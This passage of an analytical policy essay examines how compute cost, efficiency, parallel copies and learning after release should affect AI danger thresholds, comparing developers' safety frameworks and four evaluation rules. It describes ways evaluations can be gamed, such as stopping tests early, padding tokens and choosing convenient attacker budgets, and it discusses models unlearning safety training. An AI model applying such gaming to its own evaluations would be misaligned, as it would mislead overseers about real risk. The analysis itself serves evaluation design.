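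Many attacks also have costs besides computation. Suppose a biological attack requires $100,000 of computation and $50,000 of laboratory work. If computation becomes 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about two-thirds, from $150,000 to $51,000. It is also a mistake to treat today's price as permanent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that treats an attacker's costs as a possible barrier to misuse but states that this barrier may weaken as training and adapting models becomes cheaper.

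### Expensive to find, cheap to copy

Even if computation stays expensive, an attacker may have to pay for it only once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

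The published paper includes code that demonstrates the attack, so anyone can now copy the method for almost nothing. If an evaluator had recorded this capability as costing $100,000 per attack, that figure would have been accurate only for the first discovery.

Copying an attack doesn't necessarily make it free to use, however. Anthropic notes that attacking HAWK's larger keys would still take an impractical amount of computation. A simple formula separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of running it:

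c = F/n + v

- **F** is the cost of finding the attack.
- **n** is the number of times people use it.
- **v** is the cost of running it each time.
- **c** is the average cost per use.

System B spends $8,333 for every program it breaks. If 1,000 people use each attack and running it costs almost nothing, the average cost is $8.33 per use, which is what System A spends on each success. Anyone who copied all 60 of System B's attacks would have the equivalent of System C's stored list.

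How often an attack can be reused depends partly on how quickly defenders respond. No deployed product used HAWK, and Anthropic had told its designers about the attack in June, so criminals had nothing to gain from copying it. If a flaw is in widely used software, attackers could keep exploiting it the same way until most owners had installed a fix. Defenders can also pay for expensive searches, and they benefit from reusing the results too, because one discovery can lead to a fix that protects everybody.

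The $100,000 may also overstate how hard the HAWK attack was to find. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had already made progress towards an attack, thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. Expensive compute offers little protection if a few experts can get the same result without it.

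In other cases, the computing bill understates the cost. Anthropic spent a similar amount finding a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Two of its researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it. An attacker who can't easily test a result may have to pay for expert judgment as well as computation.

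### Training a cheaper model on expensive answers

Distillation can make a whole skill cheaper, not just a single result. A developer trains a smaller or faster "student" model to imitate the outputs of a capable "teacher" model. The teacher may have needed long reasoning or many attempts to find each answer, but the student can learn to produce similar answers more directly.

Suppose a teacher model uses $50 of compute per task. A team pays $500,000 for 10,000 successful solutions and another $100,000 to train a student that can do similar tasks for $0.50 each. The team recovers the $600,000 after the student has done about 12,100 tasks. After a million tasks, the average cost per task is $1.10, including the teacher's solutions and the training.

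Unlike a copied attack, the student may work on targets the teacher never saw. But it needs many examples to learn from, and it may do badly on tasks that are very different from them. Someone who has paid $100,000 for one discovery has only one example. Distillation is therefore more likely to reduce the cost of finding common kinds of software flaw than of making a rare mathematical discovery.

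Attackers without access to an expensive model can sometimes use extra computation to make up for a weaker one. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which a small, freely downloadable Qwen model performed as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining many lines of reasoning. In such cases, an attacker doesn't have to pay the price of using the leading model.

### Single discoveries and repeated attacks

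How much cost matters therefore depends on how often an attacker has to pay it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that, for some dangers, most of the harm may become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. If hardware and methods keep improving, developers with small budgets may eventually build such models too. By contrast, the number of targets, the speed of attacks and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no upper limit.

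Cost limits the damage most when every target requires new work, as when a criminal has to find a different route into each company's network. With $1 million, the criminal can attack 1,000 companies at $1,000 each. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, the same budget covers 13,000 companies.

A discovery that works everywhere is different, because one group can pay for the search and release the result to everyone else. Suppose only ten groups can afford a $100,000 search, and each has a 1% chance per year of finding a dangerous method and releasing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% per year. If the price falls and 100 groups can afford the search, the chance rises to about 63%. The high price makes a release less likely in any given year, but it provides little protection once a release has happened.

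Cost also matters less if one successful attack would be catastrophic, because a state or a wealthy criminal group could pay $100,000 for it today. If an attack requires a new search for each target, a price of $100,000 is good evidence that few people will carry it out thousands of times this year, but much weaker evidence that nobody will carry it out once.

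## Efficiency as a source of danger in its own right

The price of running a model limits who can misuse it. Efficiency also changes what a single owner can do with the hardware it already has, even if the model's score on every task stays the same. If each copy needs less compute, the owner can run more copies at once and might use them to develop better AI. A system that learns new tasks from few trials could also pick up dangerous abilities after evaluators have finished testing it.

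### More copies on the same hardware

Suppose a government's hackers can run 10,000 agents at once in their data center, and each agent takes an hour to search a program for flaws. Searching a million programs takes 100 hours. Then an engineer finds a way to run the same model with a tenth of the computation. The data center can now run 100,000 agents and search all the programs in 10 hours. A test of a single agent would give the same result before and after the change, because each agent still finds the same flaws in an hour. But the people defending those programs now have 10 hours to respond instead of 100.

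These numbers of agents are plausible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the hardware needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It expects the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years.

The number of copies of an AI can overstate how much work they can do if each one has to think for a long time. Forethought suggests that the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. If it needed 5,000 seconds, 10 million copies would do the work of only 2,000 experts. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise that to 20,000 experts, even though the AI could already match an expert before the gain.

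Extra copies help most when the work divides into independent parts, such as searching separate programs. Suppose that 90 hours of a 100-hour project can be divided freely among agents, but the other 10 must be done in order. Ten agents would finish in 19 hours and 100 agents in 10.9 hours, but 100,000 agents would still need slightly more than 10. The owner might do better to use the efficiency gain to run each agent faster, if the hardware allows it.

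*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 setups, keeping tools, prompts and total compute the same. On a financial analysis task that divided easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

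Because the total compute was fixed, each additional agent left less compute for the others. An efficiency gain lets the owner run extra agents without taking compute from the existing ones, and the owner can leave the extra agents idle if they get in the way. So the results are good evidence that ten times as many agents won't always do ten times as much work, but not that a more efficient model would be worse at planning.

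Building software falls in between. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents that built applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Larger teams can be worthwhile if the owner cares more about finishing a big project than about saving tokens. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, in nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

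Neither result provides much evidence about 100,000 agents working on one project. Attacks on 100,000 separate targets need far less coordination, so the number of copies is a better guide to the danger there.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company could also use its extra copies for AI research. If the copies found ways to make AI more efficient, the same hardware could run even more copies, which could do even more research. Researchers call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers.

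Forethought illustrates this with a simple model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, so progress speeds up.

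Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times software improves twofold each time total research effort doubles. If this number, called the return to research, is above 1, progress accelerates. Forethought estimated it at roughly 1 to 4 from past progress in AI and other software, then lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had benefited from growing amounts of hardware. The lower range includes values above and below 1, so progress may or may not accelerate.

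That model assumes AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens while people still do some of it, and defines the two terms in the title as follows:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much useful work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

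If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, most evaluators, and Forethought, would say it had become more capable. Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency, assuming that doing a task better is interchangeable with doing it more cheaply. On this view, capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that previously required a person.

Earlier economic models treated all researchers as interchangeable too, which implies that enough first-year students could outperform the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks that can't fully replace one another. Research output is then:

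R = [α<sup>1/σ</sup> X<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup> L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

- **L** is the number of human researchers.
- **X** is the size of the AI workforce, measured by how many human researchers could do the same work. It grows with efficiency.
- **α** is the share of tasks that AI can do.
- **σ** measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At 0 it doesn't help at all. The paper's main estimate is 0.61.

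The formula holds as long as people work only on the tasks AI can't do. The table applies it to a company with 1,000 human researchers and gives output as a multiple of what they would produce without AI.

| AI workforce | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 10,000 researchers | 4.3 | 11 |
| Equal to 100,000 researchers | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

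If AI can do half of the tasks, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises output by about 27%, because the company is mostly waiting for people to finish the other half. If AI can do 90%, the same gain raises output about sixfold. Greater capability alone isn't enough either. A company with 1,000 people and an AI workforce equivalent to 10,000 researchers can't do more than the work of 11,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

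An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions:

g<sub>E</sub> / g<sub>R</sub> > 1 and g<sub>C</sub> / ((1 − σ) g<sub>R</sub>) > 1

- **g<sub>E</sub>** is the growth rate of efficiency, estimated at 0.92. All the rates are natural logarithms, so this means about a 2.5-fold improvement each year.
- **g<sub>R</sub>** is the growth rate of research effort, estimated at 0.86 from the number of staff at leading AI companies.
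- **g<sub>C</sub>** is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, estimated at about 1.16.

The first ratio is 1.07 and the second is about 3.5, so both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition only barely does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of cases. Knowing its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

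Existing estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely, which is a good reason to track efficiency separately. They range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year (0.09 to 1.17 in natural-log units). Although the paper's definition of efficiency includes better work, its main evidence is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed test score, which a developer could record for its own models.

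The capability estimate is also shaky. It assumes that with each doubling of METR's time horizon, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining research work. That figure comes from a curve fitted to only 15 long tasks. The model also assumes that people will always have some tasks to do, so it doesn't cover fully automated research. If AI became better than any human at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency at that task, which may understate its importance.

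### Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a company can afford only 20 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which is above 1 if one can easily replace the other and 0 if neither can replace the other at all. When they counted all research compute, the estimate was 2.58. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is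 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If the second estimate is right, more efficient AI wouldn't relieve the shortage. Better methods let researchers do more with each experiment, but they also raise the standard a leading model has to meet, so the number of experiments researchers can run near that standard stays the same.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimated split for that year, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could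 be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

Researchers might also be able to use smaller experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Compute bottlenecks are a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that they would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress was already sustaining itself. They calculated that, for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which Claude's score rose by 16 points. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers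 think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining, but they think the feedback from AI to AI research is getting stronger. The staff survey dates from April, so it doesn't cover newer models.

Rapid progress could be dangerous even if it eventually slowed down. Forethought gives an example in which software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. After just under a year, software would be about 30 times better, and developers would have had very little time to test each new system.

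### Learning after the test

Suppose two systems both fail a test of breaking into an unfamiliar kind of industrial controller, but one could learn to do it in 20 attempts and the other would need 20,000. At five attempts a day, the first would learn in four days and the second in about 11 years. They have the same test score, but the first system's score would be out of date within days. Chollet's measure of intelligence would rate the first system higher because it needs less practice to learn.

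A model that takes little compute to run can partly make up for learning slowly. If 100 copies of the slow learner could practice at once and combine what they learned, they would need only 40 days. But an attacker may have only one controller to practice on, or each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Sample efficiency matters much more in those cases, because extra compute can't supply more attempts.

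Current models can already learn a lot during a single task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them. But this doesn't show that a model can build up new skills over months of use. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the weaker models fully completed less than a fifth of the tasks, even after feedback.

Lasting learning usually requires changing a model's parameters. Goemans and colleagues explain that these changes often cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. In June 2026, they described current language models as largely static for this reason. An agent can still save notes, but they help only if it finds and can use them.

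If developers solve this problem, Goemans and colleagues expect testing before release to become less reliable. A model that was safe at release could accidentally unlearn its safety training, or malicious users could feed it harmful data. This is a prediction, and they do not report that it has happened. For now, the risk of a model teaching itself a dangerous skill after release seems smaller than the risk of someone giving it better tools or more compute, but that could change quickly.

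### Wouldn't good tests already reflect this?

A skeptic could reply that developers don't need to measure efficiency separately, because good tests of dangerous tasks would already reflect it. If people are worried about AI speeding up AI research, evaluators can test how well a model does AI research. A more efficient model can try more ideas within the test's budget, so it should score higher.

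This is right if the test has a fixed budget and closely resembles the real work. For example, a developer could give a team of agents a real training problem, a week, and a tenth of the company's research hardware, and compare the result with what its own staff would achieve. Better ideas, lower compute use and good teamwork would all raise the score, and nobody would have to decide which of these counts as efficiency. Evaluators could test learning similarly, by letting a model practice 20 times with feedback and then scoring it on new tasks of the same kind.

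Existing tests of AI research are less complete. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. They point out that benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real language model. They also warn that AI could get much better at the parts of research whose results are easy to check, while remaining less effective at finding major breakthroughs.

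Even a realistic test would measure a system at only one moment, while an explosion depends on how fast each improvement leads to the next. Forethought proposes that companies also limit the pace of progress. They might agree not to build systems that would make software improve at more than, say, five times its recent rate unless they had put specific protections in place. This limit would cover faster progress from any source, including greater efficiency. But a faster pace can be measured only after acceleration has begun, so Forethought recommends combining the limit with tests of each new system and records of how much AI helps the company's staff.

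The skeptic's reply is least convincing for the number of copies. Testing one agent can't reveal how many the owner can run, and testing 16 together provides little information about 100,000. To estimate how many could run, a developer would need to know how much compute each agent uses and how much hardware is available, and to update the estimate whenever either changed. In the earlier example, the hackers went from 10,000 agents to 100,000 without changing the model, so a developer that tested only new models would have missed the increase.

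A single efficiency score wouldn't cover both copying and learning, because the first depends on compute and the second on the number of trials.

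## What each rule does to a danger threshold

Two evaluators can agree on what a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it crossed a threshold, because they account differently for the resources it used. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies don't lower a model's test score for using a lot of computation. But both policies refer to money or scale in some of their definitions of dangerous abilities, so efficiency can still affect whether a model meets those definitions.

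### What developers have committed to

OpenAI tries to measure the full capability that its assumed attacker could get out of a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, testers use the most capable settings, the best available software for running the model, and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. This is close to the ceiling rule, although the standard depends on the attacker's abilities. The framework specifies no token or dollar budget. OpenAI treats the result of any round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later achieve.

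OpenAI considers cost earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. One condition is that the harm couldn't have been caused with the tools of 2021, whether at that scale, by that attacker or "for that cost". An old kind of attack can therefore count as a new danger if it becomes much cheaper.

Some of OpenAI's thresholds also depend on scale. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level, one below Critical, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model that costs more to run than a team of human hackers arguably doesn't do that. The Critical level described earlier doesn't mention scaling up. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. That depends on how many copies the company can run as well as on how good each one is.

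OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, adds a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. More changes are likely. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of continuing a training run.

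Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no inference budget in its main text. Anthropic instead promises to publish a report every three to six months with its test results and its reasoning about the risks. But one of the policy's thresholds does depend on cost. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

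Suppose those employees cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all of their work for $8 billion would not meet this condition, but they would once the cost fell to $5 billion, even if they hadn't improved. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated for a given test score, this drop would take about two months. The threshold also applies, regardless of cost, if AI capabilities start improving at least twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

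For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the attacker Anthropic has in mind is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programs. This amounts to the budget rule with a large budget. A team with $5 million could pay for 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, so the cost of inference would rarely be a good reason to dismiss the danger.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes putting safeguards in place before a model reaches a critical level. These early safeguards give the company some protection if evaluators stop a test too early and underestimate a model.

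The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines the ceiling and budget approaches. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, using methods that include adjusting inference compute. Developers must get at least as much out of the model as realistic attackers could. An attacker's budget therefore sets a minimum for the testing, which is different from lowering a model's score because it needed a lot of compute to succeed.

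### Thresholds on training compute

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need close attention. California and New York set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Crossing a threshold gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing the risks, but doesn't mean that the model can do anything dangerous. These thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, without testing the model.

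Compute thresholds also treat efficiency in the opposite way from a discount. A wasteful training run is more likely to cross the line, while a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model and stay below it. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today would take 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> next year and fall below the EU's line with the same abilities.

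Using more compute for inference can also make up for using less in training. In an analysis published by MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla reports. The corrected figure still fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude would require increasing inference compute by one or two.

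Producing 14 times as many tokens may take less than 14 times as much computation, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller and uses less computation for each token. If it had a third as many parameters, the total would be only about five times as much.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU's line. If the same exchange rate applied, a user who paid for 14 times as many tokens could get results like those of a model trained with nine times the EU's limit. Extra tokens can't replace training compute indefinitely, because scores level off, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times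 as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

These results are rough. Most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute, so the analysis uses estimates, and it doesn't cover repeated attempts at the same task. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful but should allow for gains from inference. That seems right for a first filter, as long as nobody treats a model below the line as safe. Mistakes would be more serious under the MIRI treaty proposal that prompted the analysis. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, making the threshold the main protection instead of a trigger for further testing.

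Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about developers who use a model's long, compute-intensive reasoning as training data for its successor. They could build a better model of about the same size, and repeat the process, while staying under a limit on training compute.

### Four models under four rules

Suppose a developer tests four models on 100 attack tasks and requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more.

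- The **cheap model** solves 70% of the tasks at $10 each.
- The **expensive model** solves 20% at $10 a task and 70% at $1,000.
- The **memorizing model** solves 70% of published tasks but only 15% of new ones, at $10 each.
- The **learning model** solves 30% now and 70% after practicing on fifty examples, also at $10 a task.

The discount rule in this comparison divides the score by the base-10 logarithm of the cost per task in dollars. A cost of $10 leaves the score unchanged, $100 halves it, and $1,000 reduces it to a third. Costs below $10 count as $10, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and a cost of $1 would otherwise mean dividing by zero.

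| Rule | Cheap model | Expensive model | Memorizing model | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 70 | 70 | 70 published, 15 new | 70, with practice |
| Budget of $10 a task, no practice | 70 | 20 | 70 published, 15 new | 30 |
| Discount | 70 | 23 | 70 published, 15 new | 30 |
| Separate measure | 70, at $10 | 70, at $1,000 (20 at $10) | 70 published, 15 new, at $10 | 30 now, 70 after fifty examples |

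The cheap model crosses the threshold under all four rules. The memorizing model also crosses it under all four when tested on published tasks, which is a false alarm if the threshold concerns attacks on unfamiliar targets. The discount doesn't prevent this, because recalling an answer takes very little compute. On new tasks, the memorizing model stays below the threshold under every rule. Evaluators therefore need new tasks whichever rule they use.

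OpenAI followed this approach with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built the test of 20 recent flaws mentioned earlier. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test could have shown that the alarm was false, but it strengthened the case that the danger was real.

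The rules disagree only about the expensive model and the learning model.

### Testing for a maximum that nobody can reach

The ceiling rule makes the most sense when one success could be catastrophic, or when a developer can't take a model back. If a company lets anyone download a model, attackers can keep working on it for years with better software and cheaper hardware. OpenAI's legal framework covers harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A cost of $1,000 per task is unlikely to deter someone who wants to cause harm on that scale, so the ceiling rule correctly counts the expensive model as dangerous.

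However, no evaluator can test a model with an unlimited budget. Suppose the expensive model's score rises by 25 points for each tenfold increase in spending, from 20% at $10 a task to 45% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. If evaluators stop at $100, they will report 45% and miss that the model would reach 50% at about $158. Running all 100 tasks costs up to $10,000 with a limit of $100 a task, $100,000 with a limit of $1,000, and $1 million with a limit of $10,000. At each limit, evaluators still wouldn't know how the model would score at the next one.

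A developer could exploit this by stopping at a convenient point and calling the result the model's maximum. It could also avoid looking for better software for running the model. Outsiders would have trouble proving either, because nobody knows how much a better method would help until somebody finds it. Publishing the whole capability curve would at least show whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

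OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that a model has crossed it. This partly solves the problem, because evaluators only have to show that the model's maximum capability is below the threshold, without having to find it. But if they had to rule out success however large the budget, almost every model whose score rises with budget would be treated as having crossed the threshold.

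False alarms lead to unnecessary safeguards, which use compute and hinder legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. These burdens may well be justified for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but they are hard to justify for one that nobody could afford to misuse.

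The ceiling rule catches the learning model only if the evaluators think to let it practice. Under OpenAI's framework, the effort evaluators put into testing should match attackers' expected access, so they might train the model further if the company planned to let people download it. This is sensible if the model has to change its parameters to learn. But if it can learn from fifty examples in its prompt, any customer could supply them, so evaluators should include them in the test even if the company keeps the model on its own servers.

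### Setting the attacker's budget

Under the budget rule, evaluators know when to stop testing. They can also answer the question Goemans and colleagues think developers should ask, which is what an attacker with given resources could achieve in a given time. Different evaluators can repeat the test at the same budget and compare successive models. Running 100 tasks at $10 each costs only $1,000.

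But $10 a task may be the wrong limit even for an attacker with modest means. Someone with $10,000 could run the expensive model on ten targets at $1,000 each and expect to break into seven. Evaluators who clear the model because it scored 20% at $10 will miss this risk.

The attacker's best setting depends on the goal. At $10 a task, the same $10,000 pays for 1,000 attempts, and a 20% success rate gives about 200 break-ins. A criminal who doesn't care which companies get hacked would prefer this cheaper setting, even though the model scores lower there. Someone targeting one particular hospital would spend more for the 70% chance. The developer needs to decide which attacker it is worried about before choosing a budget, and it may need a different threshold for each. If it is worried about the criminal with many targets, even a 20% success rate could be too high.

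The test budget also has to allow for costs falling before the next test. If they fall 13-fold in a year, an attacker who can spend $10 a task will then get results that cost $130 today. On the curve above, the expensive model would score 48% at $130, just below the threshold. After two years at the same rate, $10 would buy what costs $1,690 today, and the model would score well above the threshold. A developer that reviews its models once a year could therefore test at 13 times the attacker's current budget, or more if it wanted a margin for error.

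OpenAI's examples of changes that may require new tests include letting people download a model, letting them train it further and adding significant features, but not a fall in price. Because these are only examples, OpenAI could still count a fall in price as such a change. A developer that relied on the budget rule, however, would need to include price changes explicitly.

Distilled models could create a similar gap. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safeguards for a distilled version of a model that it has found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is reasonable if OpenAI tested the original close to its maximum, because the smaller model is unlikely to do better. Under a $10 budget rule, this exemption would be a loophole, because the expensive model could pass with its score of 20% and the developer could then release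 a distilled version that scored 65% at $10 without testing it.

A developer could also game the rule by assuming an attacker with an unrealistically small budget, or by raising its own prices. If the budget is in dollars, doubling the list price halves the computation allowed in the test, even though a thief running a stolen copy would pay only for the hardware. Setting the budget in units of computation would remove the effect of prices, and having an outside body describe the attacker would make it harder for the developer to pick a convenient one.

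The budget for the learning model has to include a number of examples as well as an amount of money. An attacker could easily collect fifty published flaws in web browsers, but might not find fifty examples of attacks on a rare industrial controller. A developer that ignored practice would clear the learning model based on its score of 30%, even though fifty practice tasks at $10 each would cost only $500.

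### A discount that depends on today's prices

One can reasonably argue for the discount rule when total harm depends mainly on the number of attacks, as with ransomware, because a higher cost per attack then means less harm for the same money. Its gradual penalty also avoids the sharp cutoff of the budget rule, which gives full credit for a success that costs $10 and none for one that costs $11. And it keeps developers from imposing burdensome safeguards on models that few people could afford to misuse.

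The discount lowers the expensive model's score to 23. If somebody cut the cost of running it to a tenth, its score would rise to 35. At a hundredth of the cost, it would reach 70, the same as the cheap model. It would cross the 50% line, without any change in what it could do, when the cost fell to about $25 a task. That would take about 17 months if the cost fell 13-fold a year. The developer would have to recalculate the score whenever hardware became cheaper or anyone published better software.

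The formula also implies a spending limit of $100 a task. At that cost, a perfect score of 100 is divided by 2, the logarithm of 100, which gives exactly the threshold of 50, so no model that costs more can reach it. A model that could break into every target at $101 a task would count as less dangerous than one that broke into half of them at $10 a task. The limit follows from the shape of the formula, not from a study of attackers. It does make the rule fairly cheap to apply, since evaluators can stop at $100 a task, or $10,000 for the whole test.

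The score also depends on the unit of currency. If evaluators record the cost in cents, $10 becomes 1,000, its logarithm rises from 1 to 3, and the cheap model's score falls from 70 to 23. A formula that subtracts points for each tenfold increase above a stated price, like the one in the earlier example, doesn't have this problem.

Developers can also easily game the discount rule by wasting tokens. If a developer makes the cheap model produce ten times as many tokens as it needs before answering, each task costs $100 and the score falls from 70 to 35. The model no longer requires stronger safeguards, but anyone who worked out how to skip the unnecessary tokens could attack as cheaply as before. Under the discount rule, every dollar above $10 per task lowers the score, whereas under the budget rule, wasted tokens lower it only if they push some of the successes over the limit.

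Applying a discount to a threshold that already accounts for cost, such as Anthropic's for automating research, would also count the same cost against a model twice.

### Reporting efficiency separately

Under the separate measure, the expensive model would have two reported scores, 20% at $10 and 70% at $1,000. This is useful because the two models that the rules disagree about need different precautions, and a developer can't tell from a single score which ones a model needs. With the expensive model, the developer could concentrate on preventing theft, watch for customers who spend unusually large amounts on suspicious work, and test again when costs fall. With the learning model, the developer could restrict further training and control who gets to practice with it on realistic targets.

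Collecting the extra information needn't cost much more than testing under the ceiling rule. When evaluators run a task with a limit of $1,000, they can record how much the model had spent when it succeeded, which shows roughly what it would have achieved with limits of $10 and $100. This works less well if the model is told its limit and adjusts its spending to fit, and the evaluators would then have to rerun some tasks with the lower limits. For 100 tasks, the main test would cost up to $100,000. Fifty practice examples and another 100 tasks at $10 each would add $1,500.

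The danger is that nobody acts on the additional figures. A developer could report that the learning model goes from 30% to 70% after fifty examples and still release it, because only the 30% counts toward the threshold. Or it could cite the $1,000 price as a reason to ignore the expensive model's 70%, which would discount that score without a formula that outsiders could check.

To prevent this, the developer would have to decide before the test what each result will lead to. For example, it could commit to the following:

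- If the model scores 50% at any budget up to $1,000 a task, the developer protects it against theft by well-funded attackers.
- If it scores 50% at $130 a task, which allows for a year of falling prices, the developer also restricts what ordinary customers can do with it.
- If it scores 50% after fifty practice examples, the developer restricts further training as well.
- If the cost of reaching 50% falls tenfold, the developer reviews all of these decisions.

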